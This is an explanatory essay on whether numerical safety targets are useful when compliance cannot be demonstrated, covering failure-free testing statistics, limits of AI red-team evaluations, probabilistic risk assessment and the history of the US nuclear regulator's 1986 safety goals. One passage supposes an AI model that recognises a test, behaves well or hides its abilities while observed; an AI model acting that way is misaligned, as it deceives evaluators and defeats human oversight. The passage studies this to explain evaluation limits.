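# Whether numerical AI safety targets are useful when compliance cannot be demonstrated

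## What a numerical safety target is and when compliance cannot be shown

A numerical safety target is a stated maximum for the probability or frequency of a defined harm, such as one death per million people per year or one dangerous failure per billion hours of operation. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation, shipping and spaceflight set such targets, and governments and researchers now discuss them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In several of these fields, the figure is far lower than testing or past experience could confirm. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about whether a target is worth setting when nobody can show that a system meets it.

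A numerical safety target must specify the harm, the unit of exposure and the time period as well as the number. Under a limit of one harmful answer per million requests, a service that handles a hundred million requests a day could give a hundred harmful answers daily and still comply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that flight-control computers are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, pointed out that a twelve-month period would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

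### Targets, estimates, test results and legal limits

A target records a decision about how much risk to accept, while a risk estimate is a calculated or judged value for the actual risk. People easily confuse the two because both are small probabilities in the same units. A test result is a count, such as no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and estimating the risk from that count requires an inference. Demonstrating compliance requires more than an estimate. The evidence must be strong enough that a sceptical reviewer should accept that the true risk is below the target.

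A target is not necessarily binding. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists a legal limit of 1 millisievert and an objective of 0.02 millisieverts for the yearly radiation dose that a nuclear site may give to a person outside it. A site that gives its neighbours 0.5 millisieverts a year misses the objective but stays within the limit. Most of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* are also guidance, and only some refer to legal requirements. In the United States, the legal standard for reactors is "adequate protection", which is not defined by a single number. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes risk estimates as one input to judging whether protection is adequate, along with the quality of a plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance.

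### What people use targets for

Koessler and colleagues found that other industries most commonly use numerical safety targets as a pass-or-fail test for one system. An organisation estimates the system's risk, compares it with the target, and adds safeguards or stops if the estimate is too high.

A regulator can also use a target to judge rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its 1986 safety goals this way when it considers whether reactors in general need a new requirement. For that purpose, no individual plant has to show that it meets the goals, and the risk estimates only have to be good enough to tell whether a new rule would matter. Koessler and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, where a risk threshold (their term for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm) would help companies decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards.

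A numerical target can still serve as a design aim when compliance cannot be shown. Engineers start from an accident rate that seems tolerable for a whole aircraft or plant and work back to the failure rate that each part may have. Littlewood and Strigini defended the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours on these grounds. At that rate, a system has roughly a one-in-ten chance of ever failing catastrophically across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They thought the figure was a reasonable requirement even though it was orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could verify. But they also thought that whoever sets a quantitative requirement is obliged to show that the system satisfies it, and most of their paper explains why that is so hard to do.

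Supporters of targets argue that a company releasing an AI system accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one, and that setting a figure in advance makes it harder to declare any estimated risk acceptable afterwards. They also see a target as guidance for regulators, who could compare different hazards in one unit and require a result without prescribing how to achieve it. A published figure might also give courts a benchmark for judging whether a developer took reasonable care.

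Critics respond that such numbers are falsely precise, meaning they are stated more exactly or confidently than the evidence allows. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that some practitioners they respected opposed using probabilities for design faults at all, as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gave an example of how a bad number misdirects effort. A system fails if component C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of one in 100 and C of one in 100,000. If analysts give the software an implausibly tiny failure rate, C looks like the weak point. If they can justify only one in 100, the software and its backup fail together once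 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, and the engineers should work on that pair first. Ashmore concluded that software needs a realistic number where one is available.

The other objection is Goodharting (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), which means improving the measured number without improving safety. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, conceded that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that they have room to do so because estimating AI risk is subjective.

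### How much failure-free testing a target demands

The most direct way to demonstrate compliance is to run the system many times and see no failures. Suppose that each trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants to exclude a failure probability of p or more, with confidence 1 − α, needs n to be so large that a system failing at rate p would produce a clean run with probability α at most:

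(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

If the target is one failure per N requests, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure to show compliance at 95% confidence, because α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6N trials.

Showing that a system fails at most once in a million requests takes about 3 million trials without a failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 million for 99%. That is feasible for some software. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm at 320 cases per second on each processor core, including an automatic check of every result. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run 3 million cases in about five minutes. A language model's answers take longer to produce and are much harder to check.

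For a system that runs continuously with a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the same steps give t ≥ ln(1/α) / λ. A target of one failure per billion hours therefore needs about 4.6 billion failure-free hours at 99% confidence, or some 525,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same figure from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 525 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission and calculated that, with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

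"95% confidence" describes how rarely a system at the limit would pass such a test, not the probability that the system complies. To get that probability, the reviewer has to add a belief held before testing. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer with no prior opinion. For that observer, after any period of failure-free running, the chance that the system will run for another period of the same length without failing is 50:50. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets that figure.

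Tests are far better at showing that a system misses its target than that it meets it. If the target is one failure in a million trials and a failure occurs within the first thousand, a compliant system would fail that early in at most about one in a thousand such runs. If the software is then repaired, testing starts again from zero unless someone can justify counting the earlier hours, as Daniels and Tudor noted of changed software.

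### Why compliance may be impossible to show

For rare failures in ordinary use, such as a chatbot occasionally giving dangerous medical advice, the obstacle may simply be too few trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to eight public test suites for AI models, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on a suite of 520 prompts, the result excludes, at 95% confidence, only harm rates above 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass that suite 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Kaur defended such suites for more common harms, since 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to exclude a rate of one in a hundred. These figures also hold only if the prompts are independent, and test writers often produce many variations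 on one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Language models add a complication because the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small open models answered 5,694 prompts five times each, and 150 times each in a separate run. Among prompts with no failure in the first five answers, 16.0% produced at least one failure in the longer run for one model and 3.8% for the other. This is expected because five safe answers exclude only failure rates above 45% for that prompt. The overall share of failing answers hardly changed between the runs, so five samples per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate but too few to rule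 out failures on a particular prompt.

More computing power allows more trials but does not make them representative. Daniels and Tudor imagined a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without a fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Test prompts can likewise be unrepresentative of the requests an AI system receives in use. Kaur observed that a clean test result places no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless there is reason to think the two sets of requests resemble each other. Kaur compared two well-known test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Attack traffic might look more like the test prompts, but there is no large public collection of it to compare them with.

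Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because attackers look for the requests that testers missed. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the result of the last, has completed one trial, and an independent repetition means starting afresh with someone else. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought that testing could in principle settle questions of misuse if testers were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they doubted that current testers are. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

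They saw no comparable way to show compliance for harms that an AI system might cause by pursuing its own aims. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it or hide what it can do. Three million clean trials would then be evidence only of how the model behaves when observed, and running more would not help.

Some harms, such as loss of human control over an advanced AI system or a civilisation-scale catastrophe, would happen at most once, so nobody can measure how often they occur. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) adds that nobody could ethically test such a system to failure. It treats the aviation figure only as an analogy, arguing that AI lacks the base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that a specific number needs. People can still assign a probability to a single event as a degree of belief, as they routinely do when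 they bet or buy insurance, but for these harms there is no record of outcomes that would correct the belief if it were wrong.

These obstacles often occur together. For example, an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help would involve an adversary who adapts, and would also be so rare that there are few past cases to count.

### Estimating risk without waiting for the accident

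When direct trials cannot show whether a system meets its target, analysts can estimate the accident frequency through probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break accidents into chains of events, give each event a probability and combine these into an overall frequency. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure for reactors. The analyst chooses the outcome to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core, lists the events that could start an accident, and estimates how often each occurs. The analyst then uses an event tree to trace what follows each starting event as safety systems work or fail.

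Take an invented example. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. An emergency pump should start, and fails to do so once in 100 demands. A backup pump should then take over, and fails in one case out of ten. If either pump works, operators still have to establish long-term cooling, which goes wrong once in 1,000 times. Three paths through the tree end in core damage:

| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
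|---|---|---|
| Emergency pump works, long-term cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.99 in a million |
| Emergency pump fails, backup works, long-term cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.009 in a million |
| Both pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million |

The sum is about 2 in a million per reactor-year. Analysts can estimate this figure without observing a meltdown, because pipes and pumps fail often enough to leave records. But suppose the two pumps share a power supply, so the backup fails in half the cases where the first pump has failed. The last path then rises to 5 in a million and the total to about 6 in a million. The plant would meet a target of 4 in a million under the first assumption but not the second, and the data on individual pumps would look the same in both cases. The sum also omits any accident path that nobody thought of, however likely it is.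 The NRC therefore treats results as a range and relies on safety margins and several independent layers of protection to cover the uncertainty.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) judged the classical method a poor fit for frontier AI without substantial changes. The method assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, but large language models work in open-ended settings, have opaque internal logic, and can fail in ways that hide the error. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposed a version in which assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harms in society, assign each harm to a band of likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each assignment. Assessors can use these bands to compare hazards, but the bands would convince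 a sceptical reviewer that a risk is below one in a million only if the reviewer already trusted the judgments that produced them.

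## How the US nuclear regulator adopted safety goals in 1986

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its safety goals in August 1986, when its advisers doubted that anyone could calculate the risk of a reactor accident with much accuracy. US regulators had worked without such goals for three decades. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, engineers in the 1950s had too little operating experience to estimate accident probabilities, so they designed plants to withstand hypothetical accidents, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Regulators licensed a plant if they had reasonable assurance that it posed no undue risk to the public, but nobody calculated how much risk remained.

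In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already proposed that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined a serious accident as one that exceeded the radiation dose limits in the rules on where to build reactors. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC, proposed the same frequency but defined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The committee's definition would have allowed far more accidents that broke the dose limits without killing many people.

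### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until October 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the two main types of US commercial reactor. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) gives the study's best estimate for a core melt as 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 reactor-years. At the 95% confidence level, the estimate was eight times as high, at 4×10⁻⁴, and the true frequency should have only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding that figure.

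In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The reviewers could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They still valued the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. The NRC accepted their findings in January 1979 and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

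Two months later, part of the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In May 1979 the advisory committee wrote to the NRC recommending quantitative safety goals. Its members acknowledged that risk was hard to quantify and that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but they thought numbers could provide "yardsticks" for that judgement. On this view, a goal can be useful even if nobody is sure whether a plant meets it, because engineers who disagree about the plant's risk can at least compare their estimates with the same figure.

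A presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry also urged the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC replied that it was ready to issue an explicit policy that would include how it weighed safety against cost.

### The advisory committee's trial goals

The committee sent the NRC a first set of goals in October 1980. For each kind of risk, it proposed a numerical upper limit, above which the risk would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, also proposed an upper and a lower figure. He explained that if designers aim for the lower figure, their estimates can be somewhat wrong without the real risk reaching the upper one.

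The committee set its goal for large-scale melting of the fuel at less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a large amount of radioactivity. It used two limits because it thought a single, much lower figure for melting, though simpler, would be hard to demonstrate with high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and accidents in which several systems fail together. It therefore chose a target for melting that engineers might hope to support with evidence, and relied on a second barrier to reduce the remaining risk.

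To limit deaths across society, the committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, roughly a year's output from a large plant. It set its upper limit on delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant at 10 for the same amount of electricity, the low end of the coal estimate, and its goal at less than 2. For early deaths, it made the limits five times stricter.

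The committee also thought that one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. It therefore proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that a thousand deaths would count as about 4,000. It would have required spending up to $1 million to avert each delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert each early death weighted in this way. Regulators had previously made the same choices without stating them, but the proposal let anyone who disagreed see which figure to dispute.

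Industry groups chose different values. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested spending $100 to avert each person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose (ten people who each receive a tenth of a rem receive one person-rem between them). The Forum equated this with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the $1,000 per person-rem that the NRC later proposed equals $10 million per life saved. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, offered alternative limits of 100 and 0.1 eventual cancer deaths for accidents with a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

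### Arguments over the numbers

In April 1981 the NRC invited people from industry, universities and public interest groups to Palo Alto, California, to discuss what a safety goal should look like. The NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981) contains the reports of the three panels. The panel on quantitative goals, chaired by H. J. C. Kouts, thought that numerical goals would protect the public indirectly, by making regulation "less capricious and more objective". The panel advised the NRC to use these goals to test whether its detailed rules were adequate and necessary. It opposed a separate risk analysis for every licence application, because this might not be feasible and would only add a layer of calculation to the existing rules.

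Almost all the members also rejected a requirement to keep reducing risk until it was "as low as reasonably achievable", though one disagreed. The majority compared the requirement to a university withholding degrees from students who had met every requirement because the students could do better with more time.

Another panel, chaired by L. B. Lave, was more worried about what the numbers meant. It wrote that accident probabilities such as 10⁻⁷ are "on the border of what is knowable" and probably impossible to measure. It wanted the NRC to label such estimates as theoretical and publish the data, models and methods behind them. The panel also distinguished quantitative goals from binding licensing standards. It thought these goals had serious disadvantages, but that the NRC could overcome virtually all of them with careful attention.

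People also disagreed about how arbitrary the proposed numbers were. Kouts's panel found the limits in recent proposals "remarkably similar", which surprised its members because the reasons for the limits were largely arbitrary. Solomon and Nelson, in a review for the research organisation RAND, found little consensus among about 90 criteria, which often differed by orders of magnitude. The verdicts may differ because Solomon and Nelson covered ten years of proposals from the United States and elsewhere, a much wider range than the panel discussed.

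Solomon and Nelson also judged that none of the 90 criteria dealt adequately with uncertain data. They nonetheless built their own composite, under which the probability of a core melt would fall between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. They got that range by grouping the criteria they thought best and discarding the outliers, a procedure they called "simple and highly subjective".

### The 1982 proposal and the two-year trial

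In February 1982 the NRC proposed two goals in words, supported by numerical guidelines. It revised them in 1983 for a two-year trial and again for the final policy in 1986. The main numbers changed as follows:

| | 1982 proposal | 1983 trial | 1986 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, within 1 mile | Same | Same |
| Risk of death from cancer | 0.1% of the risk from other causes, within 50 miles | Same | Same ratio, within 10 miles |
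| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | No number |
| Value of reducing radiation exposure | $1,000 per person-rem, even below the risk guidelines | $1,000 per person-rem, mainly where a plant misses an objective | No number |
| Large release of radioactivity | No number | No number | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, for staff to examine |

The NRC said it included the core-melt figure because of the uncertainty in estimating deaths. To estimate deaths, analysts must predict how a molten core behaves, whether the containment building holds, where the wind carries the radioactivity and how much of it people absorb. Estimating only the frequency of melting avoids these later steps, which the NRC considered especially uncertain. The resulting estimate is easier to defend but less informative, because a melt may harm nobody outside the plant.

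The $1,000 figure determined which improvements were worth paying for. Suppose a new valve costs $2 million and would spare the surrounding population 3,000 person-rem over the plant's life. At $1,000 per person-rem, the benefit is $3 million and the valve is worth installing, but at the Forum's $100 the benefit is only $300,000. Under the 1982 proposal, the NRC would have made this comparison even for a plant that already met the risk guidelines, to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable". In 1983 it dropped that phrase from the goals and decided to make no further comparison once a plant met all the objectives. The numbers then defined a point at which a plant was safe enough, as Kouts's panel had wanted, and a plant that met them would not have to install the valve.

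The 1983 goals also left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material. The NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks, but promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low. It kept the exclusion in 1986. A plant could therefore meet every goal and still be badly protected against attack. Including attacks would have made the risk total more complete, but their frequency would have been a guess.

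During the trial, the NRC did not use the goals in licensing or require companies to carry out PRAs, and nobody could litigate the goals in its hearings. The staff compared the goals with a few past decisions about reactors in general. According to the NRC's history, those decisions mostly agreed with what the goals would have suggested, but this depended on how the staff applied the goals, how they viewed the uncertainties and what other factors they considered. This is weak evidence that the goals would have led to the right decisions, since people who treated the uncertainties differently could have reached another answer.

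The trial changed how far from the plant the cancer goal applied. A group of senior NRC staff recommended counting the population within 10 miles instead of 50. The advisory committee agreed and suggested considering a distance of one mile, an idea it credited to the NRC official Harold Denton. The distance matters because the goal limits the average risk among the people counted, and people who live farther away usually face less risk. Suppose that the yearly risk of fatal cancer from a plant is 4 in a million for people within 10 miles and 0.4 in a million for people between 10 and 50 miles away. If the population is evenly spread, 24 times as many people live in the outer area as in the inner one, and the average over the full 50 miles is about 0.54 in a million. Under a limit of 2 in a million, the same plant would pass on the 50-mile count and fail on the 10-mile count.

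### The final goals

The 1986 policy set two qualitative goals. The first is that members of the public should be protected well enough that individuals bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The second is that the risks to life and health that nuclear plants pose to society should be "comparable to or less than" those of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to other societal risks. Members of the advisory committee had disagreed about whether to require nuclear power to be safer than its competitors or only comparable. The NRC kept the weaker wording and gave no figure for coal.

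Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) support these goals:

- For an average individual within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population within 10 miles of the plant, the risk of death from cancer due to the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of death from cancer due to all other causes.

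To turn these ratios into probabilities, analysts need the background death rates. In the United States at that time, accidents killed about 5 people in 10,000 each year, and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The limits are therefore:

Prompt death: 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 2 million

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ per year, or one in 500,000

Because the objectives are ratios, these limits would loosen if Americans died more often in car crashes or from cancers unrelated to nuclear power. The NRC chose 0.1% as low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

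Health statistics could not show whether a plant met the cancer objective. If a million people live within 10 miles, about 2,000 of them die of cancer in an ordinary year, and the objective would allow two more. Chance typically moves the yearly total by about 45 in either direction (the square root of 2,000). Compliance with the limit on prompt deaths is even harder to observe. If 1,000 people live within a mile of the boundary, the limit allows an average of one death in 2,000 years. In both cases, the only way to compare a plant with the objective is to calculate the risk.

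Neither QHO limits the total number of deaths. A plant with a million neighbours may expose each of them to as much risk as a plant with a thousand, although the expected deaths are a thousand times higher. In 1985 the advisory committee had described the cancer objective as a limit on individual rather than societal risk. The committee's own 1980 proposal, which included a limit of 10 deaths based on coal, would have counted total deaths.

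### Why two numbers disappeared

NRC staff did not want even the health objectives stated separately in the policy. The advisory committee insisted that they be explicit, and the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency, included them. But the commissioners left out both the $1,000 per person-rem figure and the limit on core melts.

The committee had worried about the cost figure in 1985 and again in March 1986. Its members thought cost-benefit analysis should be only one consideration among many in safety decisions, and they feared it would become a major factor or even the main one. Their objection probably helped to remove the figure. The NRC still had to weigh costs when it decided whether existing plants needed improvements, so omitting the figure from the policy made that tradeoff less visible.

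The committee had wanted more attention to the core-melt figure, but the Commission dropped it. The Commission wrote instead that a severe accident could damage public confidence and destabilise the industry, whatever its effects on health. It aimed to provide reasonable assurance, allowing for uncertainty, that severe core damage would not occur at any US plant. This sounds stricter than one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. With about 100 reactors, that rate means an average of one melt per century and a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the commissioners may have been reluctant to publish a number that implied this. The NRC later returned to a numerical limit on core damage because it was much easier to calculate than the health risks.

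### How the policy dealt with uncertainty

The 1986 policy tells analysts to compare the mean of a risk estimate with the objectives. When an estimate covers a wide range, its mean can lie well above its middle value. The Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimates illustrate this, using the confidence levels that Solomon and Nelson give. Half of the probability lay below 4×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and 95% below 4×10⁻⁴. If the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, a common assumption in reactor studies, then its standard deviation σ and the mean are:

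σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean = 4×10⁻⁵ × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 1.1×10⁻⁴

The median is well below a limit of 10⁻⁴, but the mean is slightly above it. Suppose the Lewis group was right about the error bounds and the 95% level was really 30 times the median instead of ten. The mean would then rise to about 3.4×10⁻⁴, even though nobody had learned that the plant was more dangerous. Using the mean therefore makes the limit somewhat harder to meet when uncertainty is greater. But if analysts state too narrow a range, the mean will be too low.

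The Commission recognised that a mean estimate was not enough. Many of the uncertainties came from a lack of experience with severe accidents. Analysts were unsure how a core melts, how radioactive material escapes and travels, and how much pressure a containment building can withstand. The Commission asked them to quantify these uncertainties as far as was reasonable and to study the physical processes behind them. It also asked for deterministic arguments, in which engineers assume that a particular accident happens, however unlikely it is, and check that the plant can cope.

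The NRC backed up these analyses with independent layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. It relied on conservative design, containment, sites away from large populations and emergency planning. The Commission also asked its staff to examine a guideline under which large releases would occur less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff later struggled to define this guideline and eventually abandoned it. Companies still had to comply with all existing regulations, and the goals could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision.

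In March 1986, five months before the final policy, the advisory committee complained that it saw no appropriate guidance on how to include uncertainty in decisions. It welcomed best estimates accompanied by a full account of uncertainties, assumptions and omissions, but thought the NRC still had to work out how to use this information in a particular case. The Commission partly addressed this complaint in the final policy by choosing the mean, but left decision-makers to judge what to do when the mean is below the objective and much of the range is above it.

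### The separate views of Asselstine and Bernthal

Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal supported the policy but added separate views. Asselstine proposed that the containment building, the last barrier between a molten core and the public, should fail in fewer than one in 100 accidents with severe core damage. Multiplying this by the core-melt limit of one in 10,000 gives the one-in-a-million figure that the Commission had asked its staff to examine for large releases.

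Opponents argued that the behaviour of a molten core and its containment was too uncertain to support such a criterion. Asselstine replied that analysts had to estimate the same behaviour to compare a plant with the QHOs, so the Commission could not consistently accept one number and reject the other on those grounds. His argument is hard to answer if the NRC meant to judge plants by their calculated health risks, but it does not show that either calculation was reliable. He also criticised the Commission for postponing a decision on how to do cost-benefit analysis.

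Bernthal thought the policy left too much unsaid, though he did not disapprove of what it contained. He wanted the Commission to tell the public that, on average, severe core damage should happen no more than once a century in the United States, and a severe accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in a thousand years. For about 100 reactors, that is 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. His proposal would have restored the core-melt limit that the Commission had just removed, in a form that people living near a reactor could understand.

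## How the nuclear safety goals have been used since 1986

The NRC published its safety goals with two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) but no agreed procedure for using them. The staff proposed a plan in January 1987, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought it unsuitable and suggested another that May. The committee wanted the staff to judge the regulations by the goals, and to use risk estimates for particular plants only as a sample that showed how well the regulations worked. It warned that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but it expected the goals to help regulators make more balanced and consistent decisions.

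### The 1990 decision

The Commission adopted most of this approach in June 1990. According to the NRC's history of the goals, probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for a sample of plants suggested that these plants were safer than the QHOs required. The Commission still considered the estimates too uncertain to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". It told the staff to use the goals generically, not to decide on individual licences. For each new regulation, the staff had to document how they had considered the goals. They could compare calculated risks with the QHOs or, where too little was known, rely on engineering judgement.

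Under this arrangement, a company must show that its plant complies with the regulations, and the NRC asks whether compliant plants, as a group, are about as safe as the goals require. An error in one plant's risk estimate does little harm because no licence depends on that estimate. Errors common to all the estimates, such as a hazard that every analyst has overlooked, can still mislead the regulator.

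The goals also gave the staff a point at which to stop adding requirements. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers 2000), a paper by the NRC's chief staff official, quotes the 1990 decision, in which the goals define "how safe is safe enough" and so indicate how far to go in proposing improvements. The Commission applied the same reasoning to new reactors. General Electric and the utilities' research institute had set a design aim of less than one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times stricter than the figure the NRC was using. The Commission applauded the aim but refused to make it a requirement. Requiring it would have given companies a reason to keep such aims to themselves.

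The advisory committee had also wanted an objective for how well a plant is run, because PRAs at the time mostly reflected the plant's design. The Commission agreed that good operation was vital and a major source of uncertainty, but saw no comparable way to quantify it.

### The chain of subsidiary objectives

The QHOs are hard to calculate, so the NRC developed simpler numbers to stand in for them, called subsidiary objectives. The main one limits core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the core.

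| Objective | Limit per year | What analysts must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 5 in 10 million | Core damage, release, weather, evacuation and health effects |
| Cancer death, average person within 10 miles | 2 in a million | The same, with long-term exposure |
| Large release (definition abandoned in 1993) | 1 in a million | Core damage and behaviour of the containment building |
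| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | The same, with the time available for evacuation |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Equipment failures and human errors up to core damage |

The Commission had left the core-damage figure out of its 1986 policy, but in 1990 it called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". Whether a plant that meets it also meets the cancer objective depends on what happens after the core is damaged. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 years, the yearly cancer risk stays below 2 in a million as long as an average person within 10 miles has less than a 2% chance of dying from a resulting cancer:

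0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002

By the same calculation, a large early release once in 100,000 years meets the objective for prompt deaths if it gives an average person within a mile less than a 5% chance of dying soon afterwards. An NRC feasibility study in 2007 used figures of about 0.4% for cancer and 3% for prompt death, based on an earlier risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia. On those figures, both subsidiary objectives are somewhat stricter than the QHOs. The margin could be smaller at other plants, for instance those with weaker containment or neighbours who cannot leave quickly.

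A limit on core damage alone would let a designer neglect the containment. The NRC therefore also considered the chance that containment fails once the core is damaged, and accepted an objective of no more than one in ten for new designs of the existing type. Commissioner Asselstine had proposed one in a hundred in 1986. The Commission worried that this ratio could discourage accident prevention. Suppose a design has 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, and containment fails in one of them. Engineers then eliminate six of the nine milder accidents. The plant is safer, but containment now fails in one accident out of four, so the design misses the objective. The Commission told the staff to find a way to avoid this problem and to consider an engineering test of the containment as an alternative.

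### Why the NRC gave up defining a large release

The Commission had meant its 1986 guideline on large releases to link the health objectives to plant performance, but it had not defined "large". In 1989 the staff suggested counting as large any release that could cause one early death outside the site. The Commission instead wanted a definition based on the amount of radioactivity released, so that it would not depend on a plant's location. It knew that the guideline's limit of one large release in a million reactor-years was stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was less than a factor of ten.

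In May 1993 the staff reported that the gap was several orders of magnitude, whatever definition of a large release the NRC chose. A simplified case helps explain why. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release just large enough to count kills one of them, an average neighbour has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in that release. If such a release happens once in a million years, the neighbour's yearly risk is one in a billion, and the QHO limit is 500 times higher.

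In June 1993 the Commission stopped trying to define a large release, seven years after publishing a maximum frequency for one. The advisory committee supported the decision because it thought a definition consistent with the QHOs would be redundant and any other would replace the existing goals with new ones. General Electric had avoided the problem in its design documents by choosing a radiation dose far below what anyone would call a large release and aiming to keep the frequency of accidents exceeding that dose within the guideline.

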